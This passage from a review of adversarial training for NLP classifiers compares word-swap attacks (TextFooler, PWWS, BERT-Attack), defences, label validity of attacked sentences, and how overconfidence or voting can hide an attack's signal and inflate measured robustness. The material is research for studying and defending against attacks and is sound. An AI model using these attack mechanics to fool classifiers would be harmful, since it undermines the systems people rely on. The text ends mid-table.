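|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.5 | 16.3 |
| Noisy mixtures | 32.6 | 20.6 |
| Offline attack examples | 28.7 | 21.4 |
| Both | 38.6 | 21.5 |

On MR, the mixtures gave higher robust accuracy than the attack examples, and using both was better still, so the model seems to learn something from each that it doesn't learn from the other. The 0.8-point difference on MRPC is about three pairs out of 408.

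Zhou and colleagues also tried replacing the mixture with a single word, either drawn at random from the masked model's predictions or its top prediction. The random version is close to the fresh random swaps that Ivgi and Berant left out, and it changes nothing at test time. It worked well on AG News, where robust accuracy was 45.9%, compared with 36.0% for ordinary training. The top prediction gave 47.8% and the mixture 46.8%.

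It failed on the other dataset, where ordinary training scored 16.3%, random draws 14.9% and the top choice 16.0%. The paper labels this dataset QNLI, but its figures for ordinary training and for the mixture are identical to those for MRPC in the table above, including the average number of queries. If it is MRPC, attack examples beat random single-word draws by 6.5 points there. The masked model's input also includes the original word, so its top choice will often be that same word, which makes the top-choice version a poor stand-in for closest swaps.

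### One gradient step or several

Depth of search is easiest to vary in training that shifts the word vectors directly, as FreeLB does. The usual method takes several steps of length α in the direction that raises the loss:

δ_{t+1} = δ_t + α · g_t / ‖g_t‖

Here δ is the total shift, g is the gradient and ‖g‖ is its length. Most versions also cap the length of δ.

*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared eleven defences and found that the usual cap on the size of shifts was far too small. On AG News, BERT's robust accuracy under TextFooler was 19.1% after ordinary training and 21.8% after training on shifts capped at 0.01. It rose to 43.6% with a cap of 0.1 and 45.2% with a cap of 1, which has the same effect as no cap.

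Without a cap on how far the vectors could move, robust accuracy rose with more steps until it peaked at 10 steps for the standard method and 30 for FreeLB. But t steps of length α can move the vectors by up to tα, so we can't tell from Li and colleagues' results whether the extra steps helped by finding a better direction or by allowing a larger shift.

Yang, Liu and He (2025), in *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, come closer to separating the two. They computed shifts for 1,000 IMDB reviews with one step and with several, and found that more than 90% of the coordinates had the same sign either way. Their method, Fast Adversarial Training, takes a single step of length 0.2. It starts from a small random shift with the same signs as the shift it found for that text on the previous pass.

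Most of the computing time goes into backward passes. Training with T steps needs T + 1 backward passes per example, T to find the shift and one to update the model. Thirty epochs with one step therefore take as long as ten epochs with five steps, since both need 60 backward passes per example. The table gives BERT's robust accuracy under TextFooler.

| Training | Passes | IMDB | AG News | QNLI |
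|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 24.5 | 20.5 | 5.3 |
| Five steps | 10 | 26.3 | 37.2 | 28.1 |
| One step, start from previous shift | 10 | 37.8 | 37.1 | 29.1 |
| One step, random start | 30 | 67.3 | 60.8 | 44.8 |
| One step, start from previous shift | 30 | 70.8 | 62.3 | 48.3 |

After ten passes, one step does about as well as five on two datasets and better on IMDB. But the five-step figures come from an earlier paper by other researchers, so small differences in set-up could explain part of the IMDB gap. Yang and colleagues ran the five-step method themselves for 30 passes on IMDB. It did slightly better than one step with a random start but took three times as long, and it did slightly worse than one step that started from the previous shift.

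Training for longer gives the largest gain in the table. Going from 10 to 30 passes adds 33 points on IMDB, while starting from the previous shift adds 3.5. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary model trained for 30 passes, so some of the 33 points might not depend on the shifts.

Altinisik and colleagues took a much less favourable view of this kind of training. They tested two versions on IMDB, and both took about a tenth as long as training on word-swap attacks. On average, attacks succeeded 66.2% of the time against the first version and 71.4% against the second, compared with 63.8% after ordinary training. They conclude that training on altered text is essential for robustness. But they capped the shifts at 0.003, less than a third of the smallest cap that Li and colleagues tried, so the shifts were probably too small to help. The first version did improve clean accuracy slightly,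 from 93.5% to 93.8% on IMDB and from 85.3% to 86.6% on MR, whereas training on any of the three word-swap attacks lowered it.

Depth may still matter when an attack swaps words. A further search step can change another word and reach a combination that was previously out of range, while a further gradient step mostly refines the direction found by the first. Ivgi and Berant's online best-first search, which searches more thoroughly than online TextFooler, beat it by 11.5 points on IMDB, though the test also used both attacks.

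### Keeping the examples up to date

Wang and colleagues argue that earlier adversarial training achieved little because the attacks were too slow to keep generating examples against the current model. Yoo and Qi's data show why old examples might lose their value. They collected 1,000 TextFooler examples on IMDB that had fooled an ordinary BERT model, and the A2T-trained model labelled 94% of them correctly. But when TextFooler searched for new examples against the A2T-trained model, it still succeeded 66% of the time.

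*Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, the 2024 version of Yang and colleagues' paper, has the clearest test of refreshing. It compares models that differ only in whether they compute new shifts on every pass, every second pass or every third pass, reusing the stored shifts in between. Each cell gives robust accuracy under TextFooler, then under BERT-Attack.

| New shifts | Relative training time | IMDB | AG News | QNLI |
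|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pass | 1 | 70.8 / 55.1 | 62.3 / 48.0 | 48.3 / 33.0 |
| Every second pass | 3/4 | 68.8 / 50.0 | 60.4 / 48.5 | 48.4 / 33.9 |
| Every third pass | 2/3 | 64.0 / 43.1 | 60.1 / 47.8 | 45.8 / 32.5 |

On IMDB, refreshing the examples every third pass lowers accuracy by 6.8 points under TextFooler and 12.0 under BERT-Attack. The drop on the shorter texts is at most 2.5 points, or 20 of the 800 test examples. Ivgi and Berant found a similar pattern with word swaps, where running best-first search online instead of offline helped most on IMDB.

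Stored shifts remain fairly useful because shifts change slowly. Between one pass and the next, 77% to 97% of a shift's coordinates keep the same sign. The slow change also means that the experiment tests only mild staleness, as even the slowest schedule computes new shifts ten times in 30 passes, while offline augmentation never computes new ones.

Refreshing the examples keeps them matched to the model as it changes, but it also adds variety, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects. A model trained on the same altered input three times may memorise it. On IMDB, robust accuracy fell slightly when training continued beyond 30 passes, which the paper attributes to the shifts becoming too similar and the model overfitting to them. Testing new random alterations could separate the two effects, because they would add variety without using the model.

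### Parts that nobody has isolated

The largest gap in the evidence is how the choice of word positions affects training. Yoo and Qi measured how much time gradient ranking saves, and the attack benchmarks measured how ranking affects success rates, but neither compared models trained with attacks that differed only in how they ranked words. Random positions might work just as well for training, because they would expose the model to swaps of words that an attack ranks low and rarely reaches.

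This problem may show up in Wang and Wang's results for training on PWWS attacks. On IMDB, all three of their networks scored 2.3 to 2.8 points lower under random swaps after training on PWWS examples than after ordinary training. About a point of that drop was a general loss of accuracy. The rest is consistent with the models having learned about the words PWWS uses most at the expense of others.

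Another untested choice is whether to keep failed attacks. A2T discards them, even though they can still be useful for training. This wastes more examples as the model improves, because most attacks then fail.

An experiment with four training sets could answer much of this. The sets would cover every combination of random or ranked positions with random or loss-chosen replacements. Each would draw its replacements from the same neighbour set and use new examples on every pass. If each model trained on the same number of altered sentences for the same number of steps, the differences in robust accuracy would show what each choice adds. The set with random positions and random replacements would need no queries, so it would also show how much of the benefit of online attacks comes from fresh examples alone.

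## Do attack-generated sentences keep their original labels?

Attack-generated sentences usually keep their original labels when the replacement words come from a word embedding, but often don't when the words come from a masked language model. When the original label no longer fits the sentence, adversarial training teaches the model a wrong answer.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from the TextFooler attack. A positive review called a film "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT labelled the result negative. Most readers would probably also call it negative. But the attack counts BERT's label as a mistake, and adversarial training would add the sentence to the data as a positive review.

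### Why a search might select wrong labels

Random word swaps can reverse a sentence's meaning, but adversarial attacks are more likely to do so because they search for sentences on which the model's answer differs from the original label. The answer can differ because the model is wrong or because the correct label has changed.

Suppose that 1,000 altered sentences keep their original labels, and that the alterations have made 50 of those labels wrong. A trainer who picks sentences at random gets about 5% wrong labels. An attack keeps only sentences where the model disagrees with the original label. If the model correctly labels 45 of the 50 and mislabels 95 of the other 950, the attack draws from 140 sentences, and 45 of them (32%) have wrong labels. This share rises as the model gets better at labeling the 950. If it later mislabels only 19 of them and still correctly labels the same 45,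 then 45 of 64 sentences (70%) have wrong labels.

By this argument, a stronger search can produce worse training data, particularly when it runs throughout training. The size of the effect depends on how many sentences in the attack space have changed label, and there is no effect if none have.

Hauser and colleagues provide some evidence of this selection. For each word that an attack removed or inserted, they found the class in which that word has the highest relative frequency. On AG News, which has four classes, this was the text's own class for 60% of the words that PWWS removed and only 16% of the words it inserted, compared with about 25% expected by chance. On Yelp, which has two classes, the figures were 75% and 34%. PWWS therefore tends to insert words typical of other classes. TextFooler's insertions were close to chance, at 25% on AG News and 45% on Yelp, but they were very rare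 words. On AG News, its median inserted word occurred 18 times in the training data, compared with 736 for the median word it removed. A model may fail on such words because it has hardly seen them, even if the label is still correct.

### The estimate that 96% to 99% of attacks are invalid

Hauser and colleagues also asked crowd workers whether individual swaps preserve meaning. They collected 100 word pairs from each of four attacks and another 100 swaps shown within 11 words of context. The workers answered on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), where 5 means "somewhat agree".

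| Attack | Average rating, words alone | Average rating, in context | Rated above 5, in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

PWWS scores much lower when the context is visible, because many of its WordNet synonyms belong to the wrong sense of the word. BERT-Attack and BAE, which take their replacements from BERT's predictions, score lowest.

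Most attacks swap several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated the share of valid sentences as

Σ_i p(i) · q^i

Here p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, and q is the share of swaps that readers accept. The formula counts a sentence as valid only if every swap in it is valid. With q = 0.24, a sentence is valid 24% of the time with one swap, 5.8% with two and 1.4% with three. Averaging over the actual numbers of swaps gives a valid share of about 4% for TextFooler's successful attacks, slightly less for PWWS's, under 2% for BERT-Attack's and about 1% for BAE's. This is the basis for the paper's claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks don't preserve meaning.

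The multiplication assumes that each swap in a sentence is good or bad independently of the others. If the good swaps were concentrated in the same sentences, and quality didn't depend on the number of swaps, as many as 24% of TextFooler's sentences could be valid. This would be six times the published estimate, but about three quarters of the sentences would still be invalid.

Hauser and colleagues concede that the assumption is false but argue that it makes their estimate too high. One reason is that three of the four attacks choose the last swap for its similarity to the original, so the earlier swaps must be worse than average. If one swap in a pair is valid 40% of the time and the other 8%, both are valid 3.2% of the time, not the 5.8% you get by using the 24% average for each. But in a one-word attack, the only swap is also the last, so by the same reasoning the formula underestimates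 how often these attacks are valid. One-word attacks matter a lot to the result, since sentences with three or more swaps can contribute at most 1.4 percentage points of TextFooler's 4%.

The threshold matters less. Requiring a rating above 6 ("agree") lowers q for TextFooler from 24% to 12%. A lower threshold would raise q, but half of all five-swap sentences would pass only if readers accepted at least 87% of swaps.

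The wording of the question also affects such ratings. Jin and colleagues asked judges to rate TextFooler's sentences as similar to the originals, ambiguous or dissimilar. Morris and colleagues argue that readers may call two sentences similar just because they share most of their words, so they asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. TextFooler averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70.

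### A changed meaning can leave the label intact

Replacing "ride" with "motorbike" changes a sentence's meaning but not whether a review is favourable. For training, only the label has to stay correct, so the estimate by Hauser and colleagues is weak evidence of how many training labels are wrong.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested directly whether altered texts keep their labels. They ran nine attacks on sentiment classifiers and surveyed 378 people. Each person labelled five altered texts and five originals, all at most 50 words long, without knowing which were which. In another part of the survey, participants saw both versions and rated from 1 to 4 how well the meaning was preserved.

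| Attack | Source of replacements | Search | Correctly labelled by readers | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | – | – | 88.8% | – |
| IGA | Embedding | Genetic | 87.5% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | Embedding | Greedy | 86.8% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | Embedding | Greedy | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| FGA | Embedding | Genetic | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | WordNet | Greedy | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | Masked model | Greedy | 71.1% | 2.07 |
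| PSO | HowNet | Particle swarm | 63.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | Masked model | Greedy | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | Masked model | Greedy | 55.4% | 1.70 |

Readers labelled TextFooler's sentences almost as accurately as the originals, even though they gave TextFooler's sentences a middling score for meaning. The 2.9-point difference in accuracy is not statistically significant with roughly 210 labels per attack. For BAE and CLARE, readers did little better than chance, so training on those sentences with their original labels would add a lot of noise.

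Label preservation varies much more closely with the source of the replacement words than with the type of search. All four attacks that use embedding neighbours score between 84% and 88%, although two search greedily and two use genetic algorithms, which need many more queries. This is evidence that a stronger search doesn't necessarily produce more wrong labels. But none of these studies had readers label random swaps from the same neighbour sets, so they can't show how much an attack's choice of swaps adds to the label errors.

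Alzantot and colleagues had earlier found that 92.3% of readers' labels for 100 of their adversarial examples matched the original sentiment. Yet when they added 1,000 such examples to the 25,000 IMDB training reviews, the model labelled the added examples almost perfectly but became no more robust to new attacks. Wrong labels are unlikely to explain this result; the small number of added examples is a more obvious reason.

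### Are the replacements synonyms?

Few of the replacements are strict synonyms. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 swaps that PWWS made in AG News articles, and used a program to identify which sense each original word had in its sentence. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms for that sense, while 75.4% were synonyms for another sense of the word. Most of the rest were different forms of the same word.

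Neighbour sets from other sources contain even fewer. Among a word's 30 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embedding, Chiang and Lee found an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 in a wrong sense and 1.55 other forms of the word. The other 27 or so fell into none of these groups. BERT's top 30 predictions for a hidden word included an average of only 0.08 synonyms in the right sense.

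WordNet is a strict test of whether a swap keeps the label, because a replacement word can leave it unchanged without being a listed synonym. Replacing "recommend" with "urge" in a news article is a poor swap, but it doesn't change the article's topic. Random swaps draw on the same neighbour sets as attacks, so they also produce mostly words that aren't synonyms.

Attacks use filters to remove the worst candidates, but some filters work better than others. Chiang and Lee measured how well word similarity separates right-sense synonyms from other replacements, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random. Word similarity scored 0.98 for antonyms and at least 0.90 for random words, but only 0.63 for wrong-sense synonyms. Embedding-based attacks may preserve sentiment so well partly because the counter-fitted embedding keeps antonyms such as "good" and "bad" apart, and swapping antonyms is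 most likely to reverse a review's sentiment.

Sentence-similarity filters are much less effective. The Universal Sentence Encoder rated sentences with antonyms about as similar to the original as sentences with true synonyms. The TextFooler implementation that Hauser and colleagues ran also compares each new version of a sentence with the previous version instead of the original, so the sentence can change greatly even though each step passes the filter.

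An attack's search may exploit errors in the similarity filter as well as in the classifier. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) changes "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down". The sentence encoder gave the pair a similarity of 0.93, above the usual threshold, so an attack would have counted the classifier's changed answer as an error, although it was correct.

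To see how common such cases are, Morris searched for sentences in which at least three words could be replaced with antonyms while the encoder's similarity score stayed high. An ordinary synonym attack on the classifier succeeded more than twice as often as this search. He takes this as a sign that most adversarial examples are real classifier errors. But his synonym attack used WordNet, nobody checked its output by hand, and it could succeed with fewer than three swaps. The comparison therefore probably overstates how many of the errors are real.

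### Do damaged sentences harm the model?

Results from the low-compute defence by Hauser and colleagues suggest that a model can learn from sentences whose meaning has changed. The defence swaps up to 40% of the words in a text for random embedding neighbours and draws new replacements for every batch. These swaps must often change a sentence's meaning, and the researchers call it debatable whether such text is still valid input. Even so, clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 94.8% on AG News and fell only from 97.3% to 97.1% on Yelp.

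The paper also compares this defence with training on attacks. One alternative added TextFooler examples for the whole training set before training, and another ran a faster attack throughout training. The table gives TextFooler's success rate, where lower is better, and the training time in hours. None of these models used the separate defence that votes over random copies at test time.

| Training | AG News: attack success / hours | Yelp: attack success / hours |
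|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.0% / 0.3 | 90.5% / 0.5 |
| Random neighbours of important words | 52.4% / 5.6 | 29.8% / 9.1 |
| Offline TextFooler examples | 56.2% / 45.2 | 95.1% / 56.9 |
| Online attack | 34.5% / 160.3 | 59.5% / 107.9 |

Random neighbours beat offline attack examples on both datasets and took less than a sixth of the time. On AG News, training with the online attack protected the model best, as it did in Ivgi and Berant's experiments. On Yelp, it did worse than random neighbours, but Hauser and colleagues stopped that run after five passes, before it had converged, while the random-neighbour model trained for twelve. The offline models trained for only two passes, so their comparison with random neighbours also favours random neighbours.

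Even 179,335 TextFooler examples gave no protection on Yelp. Hauser and colleagues suspect that the examples were too easy. Yelp reviews need fewer changes to fool the model, and 26% of the examples differed from the original by only one or two words, compared with 11% on AG News. Wrong labels could also have contributed, but the experiment didn't test for this.

Morris and colleagues tried to improve the labels by making the attack stricter. Their version of TextFooler, TFAdjusted, requires a word similarity of at least 0.9 and a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, and runs a grammar checker. TextFooler produced 7,382 training examples from 9,595 film-review sentences in the MR dataset, while TFAdjusted produced 825. The researchers added each set to the original data and trained five BERT models on each combined dataset.

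Training on TextFooler's examples slightly lowered clean accuracy, while training on TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. More wrong labels from TextFooler, the looser attack, could explain the difference, but there were also nine times as many TextFooler examples. Neither set made the models significantly more robust. An appendix to *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* reports that robustness varied widely between runs and between passes over the data, and suggests that Jin and colleagues may have seen a gain because they trained only one model on each dataset.

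### Undoing the last swap

*Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reports a more dramatic result. A model trained only on attacked SST-2 sentences learned its training data almost perfectly but scored about 15% on clean test sentences. The researchers then undid the last swap in each training sentence, the one that had made the original classifier wrong. A model trained on these "friendly" sentences scored about 93%.

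Wrong labels can't easily explain the 15% accuracy. Guessing between two labels gives about 50%, so the model had learned something close to the reverse of the right rule. Wrong labels would cause this only if most of the training labels were wrong, but readers in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues labelled most altered reviews correctly, even for the worst attacks.

A better explanation is how the data was selected. An ordinary classifier scores 0% on this training set because the set contains only attacked sentences that the classifier gets wrong. Positive sentences contain words that the classifier associates with negative reviews, and vice versa. A new model can fit the data by learning these associations backwards, and it will then misread clean text even if every training label is correct. Undoing the last swap in each sentence makes the ordinary classifier label it correctly again.

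If the attack changed only one word, undoing the last swap restores the original sentence. SST-2 entries are short, so this could apply to much of the friendly set, which would make the 93% unsurprising.

The difference almost disappears when trainers add altered sentences to clean data, as they normally do. Zhu and colleagues tested this with and without an additional 30-step search that shifts the word vectors during training. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under TextBugger, an attack that swaps and misspells words.

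| Data added to SST-2 | No vector shifts | With vector shifts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4 / 38.5 | 93.4 / 47.4 |
| Attacked sentences | 92.2 / 42.0 | 90.9 / 51.5 |
| Attacked sentences, last swap undone | 92.7 / 44.4 | 92.7 / 53.8 |

Without vector shifts, the friendly sentences gave 0.5 points higher clean accuracy than the attacked ones, a difference of about four of the 872 test sentences. With vector shifts, the attacked sentences lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points compared with adding no data, and the friendly ones lowered it by 0.7. The friendly sentences also gave better robust accuracy in both cases. This is some evidence that failed attacks, which A2T discards, are worth keeping.

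### Searching under strict filters

Strict filters can keep an attack from returning sentences whose meaning has changed. On three review datasets, TFAdjusted raised the average rating for preserved meaning from 3.05–3.41 to 3.94–4.18 on the five-point scale, where 4 means "agree". Morris and colleagues had chosen the similarity thresholds by asking readers at what point they accepted the changes.

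A genetic search under the same filters used about 160 times as many queries per sentence as the greedy search (4,432 against 27), but readers rated its sentences 4.11 for preserved meaning, against 4.06 for the greedy search's. More searching did not produce worse sentences once the filters had removed most of the bad replacements. The genetic search succeeded only slightly more often, though, so it had little opportunity to select anything different.

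These ratings are averages, so some individual sentences may have changed meaning. Chiang and Lee found that TFAdjusted often puts a verb into the wrong form instead of replacing it with a synonym. Its filters allow this because the two forms have very similar vectors and the grammar checker misses most of the errors. When they introduced an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms per text, the checker reported 0.97 errors. Wrong verb forms seldom affect a label, but a model learns little about synonyms from them.

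Ivgi and Berant used moderately strict filters and checked their attack space in a user study. They obtained their best robustness from the strongest online search, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. That result would be hard to explain if search had filled the training data with wrong labels. The main drawback of very strict filters is that they leave fewer examples. TFAdjusted found a usable example for only about one in twelve MR training sentences, whereas random swaps under the same filters could use any sentence that had a permitted replacement.

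## How far can measured robustness gains be trusted?

A measured gain in robustness is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. If the attack misses more errors in one model than in another, the first model can look more robust even if it isn't. Several published gains of 20 points or more shrink or disappear under a better test.

### How an upper bound misleads

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound. If R is the true figure and m is the share of test examples that survived the attack but that a better search would break, the measured figure is R + m. The measured difference between models A and B is therefore

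(R_A − R_B) + (m_A − m_B)

An attack that misses 10% of examples in both models leaves the difference intact. One that misses 30% in A and 10% in B gives A an unearned 20 points. (The formula assumes that every permitted sentence keeps its label. Sentences that have changed label can push the measured figure below R.)

A weak test attack can make a training method that takes less compute look as good as one that takes more. In Ivgi and Berant's IMDB experiment, online training on the worst of 1,000 random draws tied with online training on best-first search when the test attack was random sampling, but fell 2 to 11 points behind under the other three attacks.

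Testing models with the same attack that supplied the training data can make the less robust one look better. Huang and colleagues' typo experiment on film reviews is an extreme case. The model trained on HotFlip examples slightly outscored the bound-trained model against HotFlip, but fell 47 points behind it when the researchers checked every permitted typo.

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained a larger model, BERT's successor DeBERTa, to recognise emotions in tweets. They added training examples from DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words. Accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 8.3% to 29.5%, but accuracy under two word-swap attacks fell, from 5.8% to 4.7% for TextFooler and from 11.8% to 9.3% for PWWS. On film reviews, part of the gain carried over to the word-swap attacks. A2T's weak protection against other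 attacks is a milder case of the same problem.

Using the model's confidence to guide an attack doesn't guarantee a tighter bound on robustness. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, generated at least 100 altered versions of each test text and measured how often a RoBERTa model labelled them correctly. In one set of tests with light changes, when the versions were made without consulting the model, it labelled 84.5% of them correctly on average, but it labelled every version correctly for only 13.5% of texts. When the model's confidence guided the changes, those figures were 60.0% and 45.0%. The guided changes caused more errors on average but caused at least one error in fewer texts, probably because they kept altering the same few words.

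### Old examples and fresh attacks

Some papers attack an ordinary model once and test every later model on the resulting sentences. Others run the attack again on each model. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, compared the two approaches on undefended models. They fine-tuned BERT on the same data with two new random seeds, then tested both copies on the sentences that had fooled the original and on fresh attacks. The table gives accuracy, with one figure for each retrained copy.

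| Test | Original model | Retrained, old examples | Retrained, fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, TextFooler | 5.7 | 45.4 / 45.8 | 3.5 / 3.0 |
| SST-2, PWWS | 19.2 | 45.0 / 45.6 | 18.7 / 20.3 |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 3.5 | 76.6 / 76.2 | 1.6 / 2.5 |
| IMDB, PWWS | 23.4 | 69.9 / 65.8 | 25.6 / 30.1 |

Retraining a model with only a different random seed raises accuracy on old TextFooler examples by about 40 points on SST-2 and 73 on IMDB. The attack picked those examples because the original model got them wrong, and a slightly different model gets many of them right. Any retrained model gains accuracy this way, whether it trained on random swaps, attacks or nothing new, so a tie between training methods on old examples is almost no evidence that they work equally well. Many papers had used old examples, and some had not stated which kind of test they ran, so Si and colleagues had to email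 the researchers to find out.

Their own training method combines attack examples with mixtures of training examples. It takes two examples, original or attacked, and blends both their internal representations and their labels:

x̂ = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j and ŷ = λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j

Here x is the representation in one of BERT's upper layers, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.7 and the two labels are "positive" and "negative", the model learns to answer 70% positive. One variant blends the vector of every token, and the other blends a single vector for the whole text.

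Under fresh TextFooler attacks on IMDB, RoBERTa scored 6.4% after ordinary training and 12.5% after training with attack examples. Training with mixtures of clean examples, which needs no queries, scored 21.1% or 22.3%, depending on the variant, and mixtures that included attack examples scored 51.8% or 49.2%. With BERT on SST-2, however, clean mixtures scored lower than attack examples, at 3.5% or 4.6% against 9.0%. The experiment did not test training on random swaps.

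The large gains from mixing did not reappear in the benchmark by Li and colleagues. Across two datasets and three attacks, adding mixtures to the attack examples in the training data raised BERT's robust accuracy by at most 0.2 points and lowered it by up to 6.9. The two papers limited their attacks differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. Training on blended labels can also change a model's confidence, which alone can affect how well an attack works.

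### When confidence hides the errors

Most attacks in this literature, including TextFooler, choose which words to replace, and what to replace them with, by how much each change lowers the model's confidence. If that confidence is almost the same for every sentence, it can't guide these choices.

A classifier computes a raw score l_c for each label c and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(c) = exp(l_c / T) / Σ_i exp(l_i / T)

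T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Suppose that "positive" leads "negative" by 5 and that a swap cuts the lead to 4. At T = 1, confidence falls from 99.3% to 98.2%, which the attack can detect. At T = 0.1, the leads become 50 and 40, and confidence rounds to exactly 100% in ordinary computer arithmetic both before and after the swap. TextFooler would therefore discard the swap, even though it still cuts the original lead by 1. A very high temperature has a similar effect because it pushes every probability in a two-label task towards 50%.

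Temperature is a number that divides all of a model's scores, so changing it never changes which score is highest. The model gives every sentence the same label as before and has exactly the same adversarial examples. Yet when Raina and colleagues lowered the temperature of a DeBERTa film-review classifier, its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4%. The rank correlation between TextFooler's word rankings before and after the change was only 0.29, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones.

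Models can become this overconfident by accident. One cause is gradient normalisation, which rescales every training update to the same length. It raised average confidence on sentences attacked with PWWS from 86.0% to 99.9%, even in a model with no adversarial training.

The correction takes three steps:

1. Find the temperature that makes the model's probabilities fit the correct labels best on a separate set of clean examples.
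2. Run the attack on the model at that temperature.
3. Test the resulting sentences on the original model. Any sentence that fools one version fools the other.

The table gives DeBERTa's accuracy on the MR film-review sentences under each attack, before and after this correction.

| Model | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.8 / 17.8 | 20.4 / 20.5 | 20.1 / 20.1 |
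| Same model, low temperature | 54.4 / 17.8 | 59.3 / 20.5 | 65.6 / 21.6 |
| Ordinary training, normalised gradients | 47.2 / 18.8 | 53.0 / 21.4 | 59.1 / 21.1 |
| Training on vector shifts, normalised gradients | 58.0 / 17.7 | 64.5 / 25.2 | 67.0 / 25.7 |
| Training on DeepWordBug examples | 22.4 / 22.4 | 26.1 / 26.0 | 37.4 / 37.5 |

Almost all of the large gains disappear after the correction. The modest gains from adding attack examples to the training data survive it (last row), which is reassuring for this comparison. There is no such check for training on random swaps.

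The simple correction doesn't always work. For an underconfident version of the model, it lowered accuracy under DeepWordBug only from 32.2% to 31.5%. Searching directly for the temperature at which the attack did the most damage lowered accuracy to 22.0%, but this requires running the attack many times. Testing on adversarial examples generated against an ordinary model is not a reliable substitute for the correction. One overconfident model scored 52.5% on such examples from TextFooler, but 18.4% after the correction.

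Voting can also hide the signal that guides an attack, which matters for defences that combine random swaps with a vote. Li and colleagues tested SAFER, which labels many randomly swapped copies of each text. Its accuracy on AG News under the TextFooler attack was 31.8% when they averaged the copies' raw scores and 78.6% when they counted the copies' votes. Because the copies usually agree, one harmful swap rarely changes the vote, so the attack gets no feedback that the swap helped. They recommend averaging when comparing defences, since no effective attacks on voting models existed. SAFER's certificates avoid this problem because they don't depend on a search for harmful swaps.

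### What the benchmarks tested

The 2021 benchmark by Li and colleagues tested eleven defences for BERT against the same attacks. The attacks could use up to 50 synonyms per word and had to keep a sentence similarity of at least 0.84. They could change up to 30% of the words in an AG News article or 10% in an IMDB review, with a query limit of 50 times the number of words. Without such limits, an attack may break nearly every example, making all the defences look equally bad.

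The attacks took their synonyms from the counter-fitted embedding, while defences that needed a synonym list had to build it from ordinary GloVe vectors. The two sets of synonyms still overlapped considerably. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 test examples under TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack, in that order.

| Defence | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1 / 23.5 / 27.2 | 10.3 / 5.3 / 5.8 |
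| Attack examples | 38.6 / 43.3 / 42.9 | 19.0 / 16.1 / 7.4 |
| SAFER, scores averaged | 31.8 / 41.2 / 39.3 | 39.5 / 40.0 / 38.5 |
| RanMASK (hides random words) | 37.9 / 45.0 / 49.5 | 22.0 / 18.0 / 36.0 |
| FreeLB | 31.6 / 32.9 / 43.9 | 29.4 / 22.9 / 21.7 |
| FreeLB without the cap on shifts | 51.5 / 55.9 / 41.8 | 45.3 / 42.9 / 39.9 |

FreeLB without its cap came first in five of the six tests. Training on attack examples came second under TextFooler on AG News and joint last on IMDB, so its value depends heavily on the dataset. This method also had an advantage over the other defences, because the trainer has to know the attack beforehand.

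The benchmark includes no method that trains on random swaps and then classifies texts normally. The closest is SAFER, which beat training on attack examples by 20 to 31 points on IMDB but lost to it by 2 to 7 points on AG News. SAFER also averages its predictions over random copies of each text at test time, so we can't tell from these figures how much its training contributed.

Two defenses did much better when they had access to the attacker's synonym list. On AG News under TextFooler, SAFER's accuracy rose from 31.8% to 46.6% and the Dirichlet method's from 28.7% to 44.9%. Ivgi and Berant's results rest on a single list, so they probably overstate the protection from either kind of training.

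Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, widened the comparison to six datasets, including paraphrase detection and commonsense questions, and to four models of up to 567 million parameters. They attacked the models with TextFooler and, on the classification tasks, also with TextBugger. Their benchmark covers three methods that shift word vectors and five that change the loss or the model's confidence, but none that train on altered text, whether the changes are random or found by search.

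Two versions of high-temperature training performed best on nearly every classification test. This method divides the model's scores by a large temperature T during training, so the model learns to push them further apart. Label smoothing, which trains on slightly softened labels, was next best on the film-review datasets. Both methods change the model's confidence, but Wang and Lin describe no temperature correction before the attacks.

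Raina and colleagues, who proposed high-temperature training, did correct for it. Both papers report results for high-temperature training at T = 10 on MR, using the same three model families and TextFooler as the attack. Each cell gives robust accuracy after ordinary training, followed by robust accuracy after high-temperature training.

| Model | No correction described (2025) | After correction (2024) |
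|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3.9 → 35.3 | 21.0 → 25.9 |
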